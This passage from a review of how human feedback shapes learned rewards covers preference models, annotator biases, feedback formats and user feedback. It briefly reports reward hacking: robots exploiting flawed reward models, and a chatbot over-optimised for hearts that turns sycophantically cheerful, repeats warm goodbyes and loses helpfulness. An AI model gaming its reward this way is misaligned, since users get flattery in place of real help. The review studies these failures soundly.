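Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When nothing in the task is random,

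regret = V(start) − (r1 + … + rn + V(end))

where V is the total reward the agent could still earn from a situation by acting perfectly. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting these into the Bradley-Terry model, with lower regret counting as better, gives a probability of 0.98 that a person prefers the first clip. Regret is closely related to the advantage function that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain feedback to virtual dogs, but it compares the agent with a perfect one instead of with its own habits.

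Knox and colleagues compared the two models by recruiting people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained or lost a point or two for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Participants first learned these values, expressed in dollars, and practised driving the van. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

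A model that always predicts 50-50 has an average loss of 0.69 on such data. The equal-weight model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Neither predicted individual answers well, since the equal-weight model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%.

The evidence that start and end states matter is more direct. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end (rank correlations of at least 0.3). They might have done so simply because they like improvement, without estimating regret. *Subjective functions* (2025) reviews evidence that people prefer rising sequences of payments, even when the total is lower.

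The value of an end state depends on what is likely to happen next, whereas the "end" in the peak-end rule concerns how the last moment felt. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a clip that stops just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no accident but leaves the car in a much worse position. An annotator who marks a loose grip before anything has fallen makes the same kind of judgement.

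The van study provides little evidence about salience, because participants had been told what every event was worth and the scenes were simple. It also involved no chance events, so it could not test the regret model's assumption that people prefer a good decision even when bad luck spoils the result. Experiments on outcome bias suggest that they often don't.

### What the wrong model does to the reward

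A wrong assumption about annotators can produce a bad reward model even with unlimited data. Suppose a developer adds 2 to the reward for every step, so that the household agent gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1. This raises the total reward of all clips of the same length equally, so the equal-weight model predicts the same preferences between them as before. But if the episode ends when the cup reaches the table, the agent now has the same reason to avoid finishing as one trained on surplus praise. Under an equal-weight model, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine which of the two rewards is right.

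Another of Knox and colleagues' proofs concerns risk. If a shortcut gains 11 points half the time and loses 10 the other half, while the safe route scores 0, the shortcut is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the gain were 9, the shortcut would be worth −0.5 and the safe route would be better. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher reward gives the same answers in both cases, ranking a lucky shortcut above the safe route and the safe route above an unlucky shortcut. Occasional inconsistency would help, because how often people choose one clip over another indicates how far apart the clips' rewards are.

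Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model avoids these failures if people judge by regret. The practical difference was smaller with the human data. Both models always led to near-optimal driving when given about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with 18 to 90. The researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the equal-weight model, which did worse than random driving without them.

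### Learning how much each moment counts

A developer who doesn't know how people weigh moments can have a network learn the weights. In Kim, Park and colleagues' *Preference Transformer* (2023), the score of a clip is

w1r1 + w2r2 + … + wnrn

where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. The network calculates each weight from the whole clip and each reward from the clip up to that step. It therefore drops two assumptions at once, that all steps count equally and that earlier events don't affect how people judge later ones.

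Kim and colleagues trained agents on three groups of simulated tasks, using between 100 and 1,000 human comparisons per task. The table gives average scores for their model and two equal-weight models, with results from training on the programmed reward for reference. The robot-arm figures are success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Equal weights, no memory | Equal weights, with memory | Preference Transformer | Programmed reward |
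|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains in the maze are large, but they don't show that people weigh moments unequally. The three models use different kinds of network, so the improvement could come from the weights, the handling of history or the architecture. Preference Transformer also did well when the preferences came from a program that added up rewards with equal weight. That program had no unequal weights to discover, so at least part of the model's strength must come from something else.

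Kim and colleagues also plotted the learned weights for two clips from the maze. In a successful clip, the weight rose sharply when the agent turned towards the goal, and in a failed one, it rose sharply when the agent flipped over. Both events are striking and also matter a great deal to the outcome, so the plots can't show whether the weights follow salience or importance. A better test would use events for which the two differ, such as the drop and the detour in the red-cup episode. The researchers also gave the preferences themselves, and they may attend to different things from paid annotators.

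It is also unclear which part of the model would absorb an annotator's bias. If a drop lowers a clip's score by 0.6, the network could represent this as a weight of 0.6 and a reward of −1, or as a weight of 0.2 and a reward of −3. In the first case, the weight absorbs the annotator's excessive attention to the drop. Because the agent trains only on the rewards, it gets three times the penalty in the second case. Other clips narrow down the possibilities, but the training loss does not favour putting the bias in the weights.

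*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives more weight to steps that match expert demonstrations. It cites Kahneman's work on salient moments in support, but its weights reflect what experts do, which may differ from what annotators notice.

### What happens before a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested a peak-based account against the moments when people chose to correct a robot. They used 876 corrections by 120 people, who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop and redirect it at any time. Nobody asked participants about a particular second, so the decision to step in resembles a negative event mark.

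The study compares two accounts of how a person's opinion of the robot changes before an intervention at step c. V(t) is the value the person places on the robot's behaviour at step t.

- Steady decline: V falls at every step until c.
- Peak and drop: V rises until some step p, then falls at every step until c.

The first account comes from research suggesting that people monitor actions continuously and intervene when errors have built up. The second is inspired by the peak-end rule. Since nobody can observe the peak p, a program alternated between fitting V to the current guesses for the peaks and moving each peak to a high point in the fitted V that came before a large enough fall. In both accounts, a network calculated V from features of the movement, such as distance to the goal and how closely the arm followed the path an observer might expect.

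Nobody can observe V either, so the researchers tested how useful each fitted version was for two predictions. In goal inference, they used V to infer where the person wanted the arm to go, and measured the mismatch between the predicted and correct distributions of possible goals (zero means a perfect match). In correction forecasting, another network used the recent history of V to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table gives the errors with 95% confidence intervals.

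| Account | Goal inference error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.94 ± 0.03 seconds |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 ± 0.064 | 1.11 ± 0.03 seconds |

Steady decline did better on both goal inference and forecasting, though the forecasting result is firmer because the confidence intervals for goal inference overlap slightly. These versions of the two accounts compare each step only with the next. When the researchers compared all pairs of steps, the forecasts from peak and drop improved at some settings but were never as good as those from the step-by-step version of steady decline. Shuffling the order of the fitted values made forecasts worse under both accounts, which shows that the way V changed over time contained information about when people would intervene.

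If people typically stepped in because the robot had fallen from a memorable high point, peak and drop should have predicted their interventions better. The results fit more easily with people watching small deviations add up until they decide to step in. But the fitting may have put peak and drop at a disadvantage. The program had to estimate an extra unknown for every correction, and it didn't allow a peak in the first fifth of the time before the intervention, so the fitted V had to rise at first even when V had actually fallen from the start.

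The study also does not directly test the peak-end rule, which describes how people summarise an experience once it is over, because its participants were reacting to something still in progress. "Peak" in the study means the best moment before things got worse, whereas in the peak-end rule it means the most intense moment, which for a bad experience is the worst one. Annotators who rate a finished episode from memory could still follow the rule.

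The result raises a different problem for event marks, because the Playhouse loss would put the whole penalty on the final event before the click even if the annotator's opinion had been sinking for ten seconds. A developer could instead train utility to decline gradually before each negative mark, as in the steady-decline account. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use their fitted values to train a robot, so nobody yet knows whether training a gradual decline would improve behaviour.

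### Simulated teachers

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers often test reward learning on programs that imitate annotators and their faults. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a widely used set of such teachers. One answers at random more often when two clips are close in reward, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one is short-sighted. The short-sighted teacher adds up

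0.9^(n−t) × rt

over the steps t = 1 to n, so a step counts for less the further it lies from the end. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the total weight. This imitates an annotator who remembers the end best, but it has no counterpart to the peak in the peak-end rule. A smashed vase at the start of the clip would have almost no effect on the teacher's answer.

Lee and colleagues found that learning often suffered when teachers gave wrong answers, either through mistakes at a fixed rate or through randomness. A short-sighted teacher's errors are different because they always go in the same direction. Suppose two 50-step clips differ only in that the cup falls at step 5 in one and at step 45 in the other. The late drop counts 68 times as much, so the teacher always prefers the clip with the early drop. A reward model that takes only the current situation as input has to give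 both drops the same penalty, so it can't fit this preference and treats it as noise. A model with memory can fit the preference perfectly by learning that late drops are worse. An agent trained on its scores would have a reason to be careful with cups near the end of an episode and careless near the beginning.

The more flexible model therefore predicts the teacher better and gives the agent a worse lesson. The Playhouse utility network has the same flexibility.

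Other work has reused these teachers, including *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from unreliable preferences. A method that succeeds with them can cope with the faults programmed into them, which may not be the faults people have. Kim and colleagues compared human preferences with those of a program that added up the task reward, and the two often disagreed. In the maze, for instance, people considered which way the agent was facing, which was not part of the program's calculation.

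### Peaks that the learner overvalues

A learning algorithm can also produce a bias towards peaks without a human judge. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the other 12.81.

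The network learned with eligibility traces, which pass part of the credit for each surprising reward back to earlier steps. A setting, λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the credit reaches. With plain gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the error, the network wrongly ranked the peak path above the steady one when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5. A reward of 10 caused one large change to weights that all the estimates shared, and the many small rewards did not offset it. The mistake disappeared with RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser that scales down each change according to the recent size of the gradients.

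Veselý and colleagues suggest that human peak-end effects may have a similar origin. Their evidence for this is weak, because they used a network with 16 hidden units on a two-path task and measured no human judgements. The experiment does suggest that when a trained agent favours striking rewards, the annotators aren't necessarily to blame, so a developer should check the learning algorithm before trying to correct the feedback. Adaptive optimisers are standard in deep reinforcement learning, so this fault is probably uncommon in large systems.

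### Trusting some judgements less

Instead of modelling how a bias works, a developer can give less weight to judgements that look biased. The Bradley-Terry model has an optional rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(A) − s(B))))

When two options differ in reward by 1, the probability that a person chooses the better one is 0.73 if β is 1 but only 0.52 if β is 0.1. A low β means the person's choice is weak evidence of which option is better, so the choice has less influence on training. Developers usually use one value of β for all annotators and comparisons.

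In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) propose a separate β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information, and β falls as this estimate rises. The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so an annotator who avoids a well-known bias keeps full influence.

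Horter and colleagues tested this on psychology-style test questions with known correct answers. Their simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these preferences with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With a variable β, it reached 67.6%. The gain in accuracy depended heavily on how often the judge recognised the bias. It was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

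The method could reduce rewards that are too large if it were applied to event marks. If a judge lowered β from 1 to 0.1 for marks on the harmless drop, the learned penalty under the Playhouse loss with C = 1 would shrink from 0.87 to about 0.15. The detour round the vase would still earn almost nothing, because reducing the influence of marks doesn't raise the reward for unmarked detours. To raise it, the judge would also have to question whether the annotators were right to leave those detours unmarked.

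The judge would also need to know that the drop was harmless. In Horter and colleagues' tests, logic or statistics determined the right answer. Household recordings have no such standard, and a judge that could determine how much each event mattered could supply the reward directly. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Few disputes about cups and detours would meet that condition.

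### Whether a better model removes the bias

A model that predicts annotators more accurately will, by default, also copy their biases more accurately. For example, a reward model with memory could reproduce the peak-end rule exactly as a sum of step-by-step penalties. With the discomfort ratings 2, 5, 8 and 4 from the earlier example, the average of the highest rating so far and the latest one is 2, 5, 8 and then 6. If each step's penalty is the change in this average, starting from zero, the penalties are 2, 3, 3 and −2. They add up to 6, the peak-end score for the whole experience. An agent trained to minimise the total penalty would learn to prolong a painful episode with a milder ending, as in the longer trial of the cold-water experiment.

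In a footnote, Early and colleagues ask whether an agent that has learned a person's bias should maximise the reward with or without that bias. They leave the answer to others, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias in either case. Their example is a holiday planner that learns from star ratings and spends more of the budget on a few key moments because those determine the rating. Some customers might be content with that, since they will keep the memories. Keeping the bias is harder to defend in a household robot that neglects vases because its annotators overlooked them.

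To remove the bias, the developer must also separate what the annotator values from how the annotator notices and remembers, and train the agent only on the values. Horter and colleagues cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan showing that this can succeed when the researcher knows the form of the irrationality. When modelled explicitly, irrational behaviour can even reveal more about a person's goals than perfectly rational behaviour would. But annotators' judgements alone are rarely enough to separate values from attention and memory, as the two explanations of a dropped cup in Preference Transformer illustrate. Knox and colleagues could compare their models with the true values because they had set the value of every coin and sheep themselves. For household recordings, developers would need a comparable outside measure, such as the cost of the damage or the agent's chance of success when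 it continues from each point.

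## Trials of feedback formats: marking some moments or judging them all

Developers can change what they ask annotators to do instead of correcting for annotators' biases afterwards. With event marks, an annotator can miss an event, notice it but leave it unmarked, or put the mark in the wrong place. Other formats prevent some of these errors but usually require more work or introduce a different bias. Most trials of these formats tested whether the feedback was usable or trained a better agent, so they give only indirect evidence about missed events.

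### Drawing a curve over the whole episode

In reward sketching, annotators must rate every moment of a recording. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used it in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* to annotate recordings of a robot arm lifting and stacking objects. Annotators slide through the recording and draw a line whose height, from 0 to 1, shows how far the robot has progressed towards its goal. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and has 200 frames, and annotators cover hundreds of frames a minute, so a recording takes about a minute at most. At the same pace per second of footage, a five-minute household episode could take up to a quarter of an hour.

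Annotators largely agreed about which of two frames in an episode was better, but they often used the scale differently. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of the frames. If an annotator's curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model has to score the first frame at least 0.1 higher. A second rule separates frames in which the robot has reached its goal from the rest. A rise of 0.3 in the curve creates the same requirement as a rise of 0.7. The loss never directly compares two frames that differ by less than 0.2, so if an annotator raised the curve by 0.1 for the detour round the vase, the model's scores didn't have to reflect it.

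A sketch records how long something lasted, which a click does not. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted height of the curve, so a robot that idles for two minutes where the curve is low gives up two minutes of higher reward.

With sketching, annotators no longer decide whether to mark an event, but they can still fail to notice one. An annotator who overlooks a near miss will continue the line unchanged, and the result looks the same as a considered judgement that nothing changed. Asking for progress also introduces a bias against careful detours, because they bring the cup no closer to the table. Cabi and colleagues add that sketching is hard when speed matters or when movements repeat, as in walking.

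The early reward models gave high scores to some undesirable behaviour, and the trained robots exploited this. Annotators then sketched episodes that showed the problem, and the researchers retrained the model, typically two or three times per task. Retraining this way corrects errors that somebody can see in the robot's behaviour, but not faults that annotators overlook every time.

### Rating during an experience and after it

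Judging moment by moment may also change the judgements. Warsinke, Spang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study*, had 20 people each watch eight one-minute videos in virtual reality. During four of the videos, a sound every ten seconds prompted participants to rate their feelings on a grid. After each of the other four, they gave a single rating from memory. The table shows how pleasant they found the videos on a scale from 1 to 9.

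| Type of video | Average of ratings during the video | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and exciting | 5.01 | 6.25 |
| Pleasant and calm | 5.63 | 6.80 |
| Unpleasant and exciting | 4.64 | 4.00 |
| Unpleasant and calm | 4.71 | 3.52 |

People gave more extreme ratings after the videos than during them for all four types of video, although chance could explain the difference for unpleasant, exciting videos. The gap between the two calm types was 3.28 points afterwards and 0.92 during the videos. Ratings of excitement did not differ reliably between the methods.

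The more extreme ratings fit the peak-end rule, but other factors could also explain them. Averaging several ratings pulls the result towards the middle, the two methods used different screens, and each person rated different videos with each method. Warsinke and colleagues could not tell which method came closer to what people had felt. A developer who combined both kinds of rating would at least have to rescale them, since a one-point difference means more in one than in the other.

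### Asking annotators for key points

Rating every moment is laborious, so some developers ask annotators to mark only the important ones. Yuan and colleagues told their annotators that keypoints are frames that carry important information or show a clear change, such as a person coming into view, an object moving, a turning point or a switch to another camera. For recordings of an agent in a maze, they asked mainly for key movements and turns. All of these are easy to see, and a camera switch doesn't matter to the agent's task. This format leaves annotators to both notice and choose the moments, and these instructions probably strengthen the preference for salient events.

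Key points do avoid one problem with event marks. They don't become rewards, so the agent can't earn anything by passing the same one repeatedly. Instead, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the nearest key point from the agent's current situation, then gave the agent this prediction as an intermediate goal. With key points added, the algorithm's average score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in a medium-sized maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in a large one, although results varied widely across the three training runs for each. Evenly spaced points might have helped as much, so the gains don't show that people picked the right moments.

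The same project tested whether better guidance makes annotators more accurate, but it used comparisons instead of key points. Experts first judged 300 clips of simulated cars turning left at a junction. Crowd workers then judged clips under three conditions: with only a task description, with five worked examples added, and with both the examples and a filter. The filter discarded labels from workers who disagreed too often with experts on a small test set. Accuracy improved with each addition and reached 98% agreement with the experts.

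Part of that gain comes from discarding labels. The driving task also had explicit rules, such as preferring a car that reaches the finish to one that doesn't, so the workers mostly had to apply those rules correctly. For event marks, a similar filter would remove careless annotators but keep any bias the experts share. If the experts had overlooked the detour round the vase, the filter would penalize a worker who marked it.

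### Letting a program choose the moments

Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAB*, took the choice of moments away from the annotator. Their participants played a video game and then watched the recording to report how their excitement had risen and fallen. Reporting this for a whole session roughly doubles the time it takes, and people tire. PREFAB reduces the work in four steps:

1. A neural network predicts the player's excitement over the session from the screen images, the game's log and facts about the player, such as age and favourite games.
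2. A program finds the peaks and troughs of the predicted curve and cuts a clip of at least five seconds around each, merging clips that overlap.
3. The player rates only these clips.
4. The program fills each gap by continuing the average slope from the second half of the preceding clip.

The last step makes the strong assumption that the curve keeps its slope through unmarked time. Suppose an annotator used this method to rate the household agent's progress, and the curve was rising by 0.05 a second at the end of the clip in which the agent shuts the cupboard. The program would continue that rise through the next two minutes and add 6 points, even though the agent was idle. The Playhouse loss would treat the same unmarked minutes as no change. Since each clip starts from the filled-in value before it, the error would also raise every later part of the curve.

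Moon and colleagues trained the network on ratings from more than 120 people who had played nine games. They compared the clips it chose with the peaks and troughs in people's complete ratings, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed regions and wrongly chosen ones. PREFAB scored higher than random clips, evenly spaced clips, clips around changes in the game score, and a network trained to predict absolute levels of excitement, but its F1 score was still below 0.7 out of 1. Clips around changes in the game score did poorly, probably because excitement often depended on the situation. For example, players mentioned running low on health when the only health pack lay behind their enemies.

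In the second study, 25 people played three sessions of a two-minute shooting game and rated each session by a different method: full annotation, PREFAB with previews, or PREFAB without previews. In a preview, the player watched each clip once before rating it. People reported less mental and physical effort using PREFAB with previews than using full annotation, and more confidence in their ratings. They judged the curves from these two methods about equally accurate. Sixteen people preferred PREFAB with previews, seven preferred full annotation and two preferred PREFAB without previews. Without previews, many found the clips stressful because they were so short, and people judged the resulting curves less accurate.

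PREFAB saved effort more than time. The clips covered about 68% of a session on average, so watching each one twice, once as a preview, could take 136% of the session's length. With previews, the method saves time only when the clips cover less than half of the recording, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions. It also needs complete ratings from other people before it can choose any clips.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on effort. The researchers took each person's full set of ratings, kept only those inside selected clips, and filled in the rest. The reconstructed curves agreed moderately well with the originals (a concordance of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the ratings inside the clips came from the original curves, so this tests how well the gaps were filled in and provides little evidence about whether someone rating isolated clips would give the same answers.

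For event marks, a similar program would stop annotators from skipping the dull parts, but its own choices could be biased. Moon and colleagues cite the peak-end rule as a reason to concentrate on peaks. That may be sensible for recording a player's feelings, but the rule describes which moments dominate people's memories, and those may not be the moments that matter to a task. A program trained on earlier event marks would keep showing annotators drops and pick-ups but never the detour, so they couldn't correct the omission.

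Short clips also don't eliminate lag. Moon and colleagues cite evidence that people take about one to three seconds to register a change in their feelings on a continuous scale. In a five-second clip, the rating of an event could therefore come near the end of the clip or after it is over.

### Labelling steps up to the first error

Written reasoning divides naturally into steps, so annotators can judge one step at a time without choosing which moments to judge. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the PRM800K dataset, which has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first incorrect one. The researchers chose this stopping point to simplify comparison with labels on whole solutions and to keep the amount of work similar for both kinds of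 label, because deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake.

To test format directly, Lightman and colleagues had their large reward model label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole, then trained smaller models on each kind of label. Models trained on step labels were better at picking out correct solutions, whatever the size of the dataset. Because the labels came from a model, the result shows the value of locating errors more than people's reliability in finding them.

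Requiring annotators to judge every step prevents them from skipping the ones that don't stand out. The researchers also chose mostly solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers. Since people miss fewer targets when targets are common, this selection may have helped annotators find errors.

Annotators who stop at the first error label early steps more often than late ones. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, step 20 gets a label in only 38% of solutions and step 50 in 8%. The reward model therefore learns least about late steps and nothing about what follows a mistake. This matters less in mathematics, where one error usually makes the answer wrong, than in household tasks, where an agent can pick up a dropped cup. In the failed agent logs that Qi and colleagues examined step by step, annotators who stopped at the first error would have left most errors unlabelled.

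Other researchers filled in the missing labels by assumption. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure in which annotators found the first significant error and every later step counted as incorrect. Applied to the red cup, this rule would penalize the recovery as well as the drop. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adopts the same convention but notes that a later step may not depend on the faulty one. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, instead allows several errors per protocol and doesn't automatically count the steps after an early error as wrong.

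Many newer projects replace most of the human labelling with programs or AI models, which don't tire. Their errors have other causes:

- **Continuing from each step.** *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by how often continuations from them succeed, much as Shen and colleagues located decisive errors in agent logs. People who reviewed 450 of the labels corrected 46, or about 10%.
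- **Checking a formal proof.** *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. One sound step received an "incorrect" label because the translation named a known result in a form that the installed version of Lean's library did not accept.
- **Asking two language models.** In *StepSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 labels the safety of an agent's steps and a second model reviews each label. Both see only what had happened up to that point, and an automatic check rejects labels that refer to later events. This protects against outcome bias, but the two models may still overlook the same things.

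Automatic labels also depend on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* flags the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a standard test, counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. As training continued, the number of flags that came before the error step labeled in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect the different definitions explain most of the mismatch but did not test this directly.

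### Learning each step's share from one verdict

Annotators could also stop locating errors altogether and leave that to a learning algorithm. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) train a network on verdicts that an episode, or its opening part, was acceptable or unacceptable. The network gives every step a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to get the probability that the episode is still acceptable:

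P(acceptable) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

The penalty for step t is −ln(pt). If four steps have factors of 1, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability is their product, 0.17, and the penalties are 0, 0.05, 1.61 and 0.11. The third step accounts for most of the total penalty. A step gets a low factor if similar steps occur mainly in rejected episodes, so the network could in principle learn to give loose grips low factors even if no annotator ever noticed one.

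The researchers tested this on simulated robots and used a program to supply the verdicts. In all eight tasks in their main results, the trained agents stayed within a safety limit of 25, although they were never given that limit. Each task used roughly 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes.

A fault is harder to locate when the only verdict comes at the end of an episode. With 5,000 episodes labelled this way, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had an average safety cost of 50.8, twice the limit. With a verdict every 20 steps, 1,000 episodes brought the cost down to 21.3. Two of the four robots tested with end-only verdicts stayed within the limit, so the extra verdicts matter more for some tasks than others.

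Low and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a person judged whether the HalfCheetah robot fell over. After training on 100 labelled episodes per run, the robot stayed upright in 66.7% of test episodes, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% for two other methods. The trial used only 30 test episodes per method, and a fall is a highly salient failure.

This format removes two of the annotator's decisions, which moments to mark and where to put the marks. But it makes a missed event more damaging, because the wrong verdict applies to the whole episode. If an annotator doesn't see the agent scrape the vase and accepts the episode, the network learns that scraping is acceptable. The peak-end rule and outcome bias can also distort verdicts made from memory. Low and colleagues showed that their method often tolerated randomly wrong labels, but errors aren't random when annotators overlook the same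 events.

The method also assumes that once an episode becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. This assumption fits an agent that breaks a vase better than one that drops a cup and picks it up. The method can't distinguish a harmful behavior from a harmless one that always occurs with it.

### Checking what went unmarked

A developer who wants to keep event marks can measure what the marks leave out. The simplest audit is to show annotators short clips of random unmarked moments and ask whether the agent's behaviour was good, bad or neither. The set should also include some marked moments, so annotators can't guess that every clip was unmarked. Each clip needs some footage from before the moment, because people can't judge a grip, for example, without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

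In an invented example, a five-minute Playhouse recording consists of 100 three-second clips, of which 14 contain one mark each and 86 are unmarked. Annotators then see 1,000 unmarked clips from many episodes and judge 50 of them, or 5%, good or bad. At that rate, the 86 unmarked clips contain about 4.3 overlooked events, so the overall probability of marking an event is 14 / (14 + 4.3), or 0.77.

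Breaking the result down by kind of event makes it more useful. If 30 of the 50 clips show the agent avoiding an obstacle, there are about 2.6 unmarked avoidances per episode. If raters had marked only 0.4 avoidances per episode, their probability of marking one would be 0.13. At 15 seconds per clip, the audit would take a little over four hours.

Asking about a clip draws attention to it. This is the purpose of the audit, but it also complicates the result, because people may call an action good when asked even though they would never have thought it worth a click. To distinguish this from a failure to notice the action, the developer could ask the original annotators soon after they finish whether they remember seeing it.

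Random clips are also inefficient for finding rare events. An event that happens in one of every 100 episodes would appear in about one clip in 10,000, so planted events would work better. An audit can't reveal a fault that people fail to recognise even when they look at it, such as the silent error that put a website in the wrong folder. Finding such a fault requires an outside measure, such as rerunning the agent from successive steps.

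A measurement in *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such an audit. People wrote one comment on each episode of a software agent's work, saying what it had done well or badly. A language model turned the comments into general criteria, and another model judged every episode by them. The researchers then calculated two proportions:

coverage = points in people's comments that match a judgement by the model / all points in people's comments

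redundancy = judgements by the model that match no comment / all judgements by the model

The best sets of criteria covered 60% to 88% of people's points, depending on the task type. Zhu and colleagues treat redundancy as a flaw in the criteria and try to minimise it, but it could equally be read as a rough measure of what people left unsaid. When people checked a sample of the model's judgements, they found 92% fully correct, so many of the unmentioned strengths and weaknesses were probably real. They may not have been important, though, and a person who writes one comment has good reason to leave out minor points. Asking the original commenters about them would show which they had missed and which they had considered too trivial to mention.

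## Feedback that users volunteer, and attempts to correct for who speaks up

A developer can ask paid annotators about the moments they skipped, but users of a released product respond only when they choose to. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, copy an answer, keep or delete suggested code, or complain in their next message. Each of these works much like an event mark, but users are unpaid and most rarely give any.

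### How few interactions get a response

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers with a thumb up or down. That is a rating for 0.6% of messages, or roughly one for every two developers.

The developers revealed more in their follow-up messages. A language model labelled the tone of these messages, marking about 7% of all messages as negative and about 1% as positive. On a sample that two people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

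*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the thumbs on answers from Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. In contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. The users and products differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Another plausible reason for the contrast is that a complaint in the chat can produce a better answer, while praise usually changes nothing. A developer who trained on follow-up messages might therefore learn mostly from failures, and one who trained on thumbs mostly from successes.

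Conversations that attract feedback also differ from the rest. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Length may partly cause the complaints as well as reflect trouble, because longer conversations give users more chances to complain. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group and that the rates in their conversations don't carry over to ordinary use.

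Even a written response can be hard to label as positive or negative. In one example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a user called an answer good and then asked the chatbot to continue from step 17, and the annotators counted the message as both. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may also be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong.

### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

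In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the heart symbols that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. About 0.1% of answers get one. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the chatbot, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were more closely related to whether people kept using the chatbot. When the share of answers that a new user marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs up.

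Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer will get a heart. They used a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, and counted every answer without one as a zero. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

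The clustering by topic probably did less harm than the habit of giving hearts to goodbyes. During training, a program generated four answers to the same prompt and chose among them by score. If a topic rarely gets hearts, all four scores are lower and the choice stays the same, but a warm closing line can raise one answer's score above the other three.

In a live test, giving the heart reward a small weight alongside helpfulness and safety raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

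This is one of the few documented cases in which a habit in how people mark responses reappears in a trained model's behaviour. Han and colleagues did not retrain the model without the goodbyes, so the connection is an inference, though a small one. The reward model also predicted hearts accurately, including those given for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an answer. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

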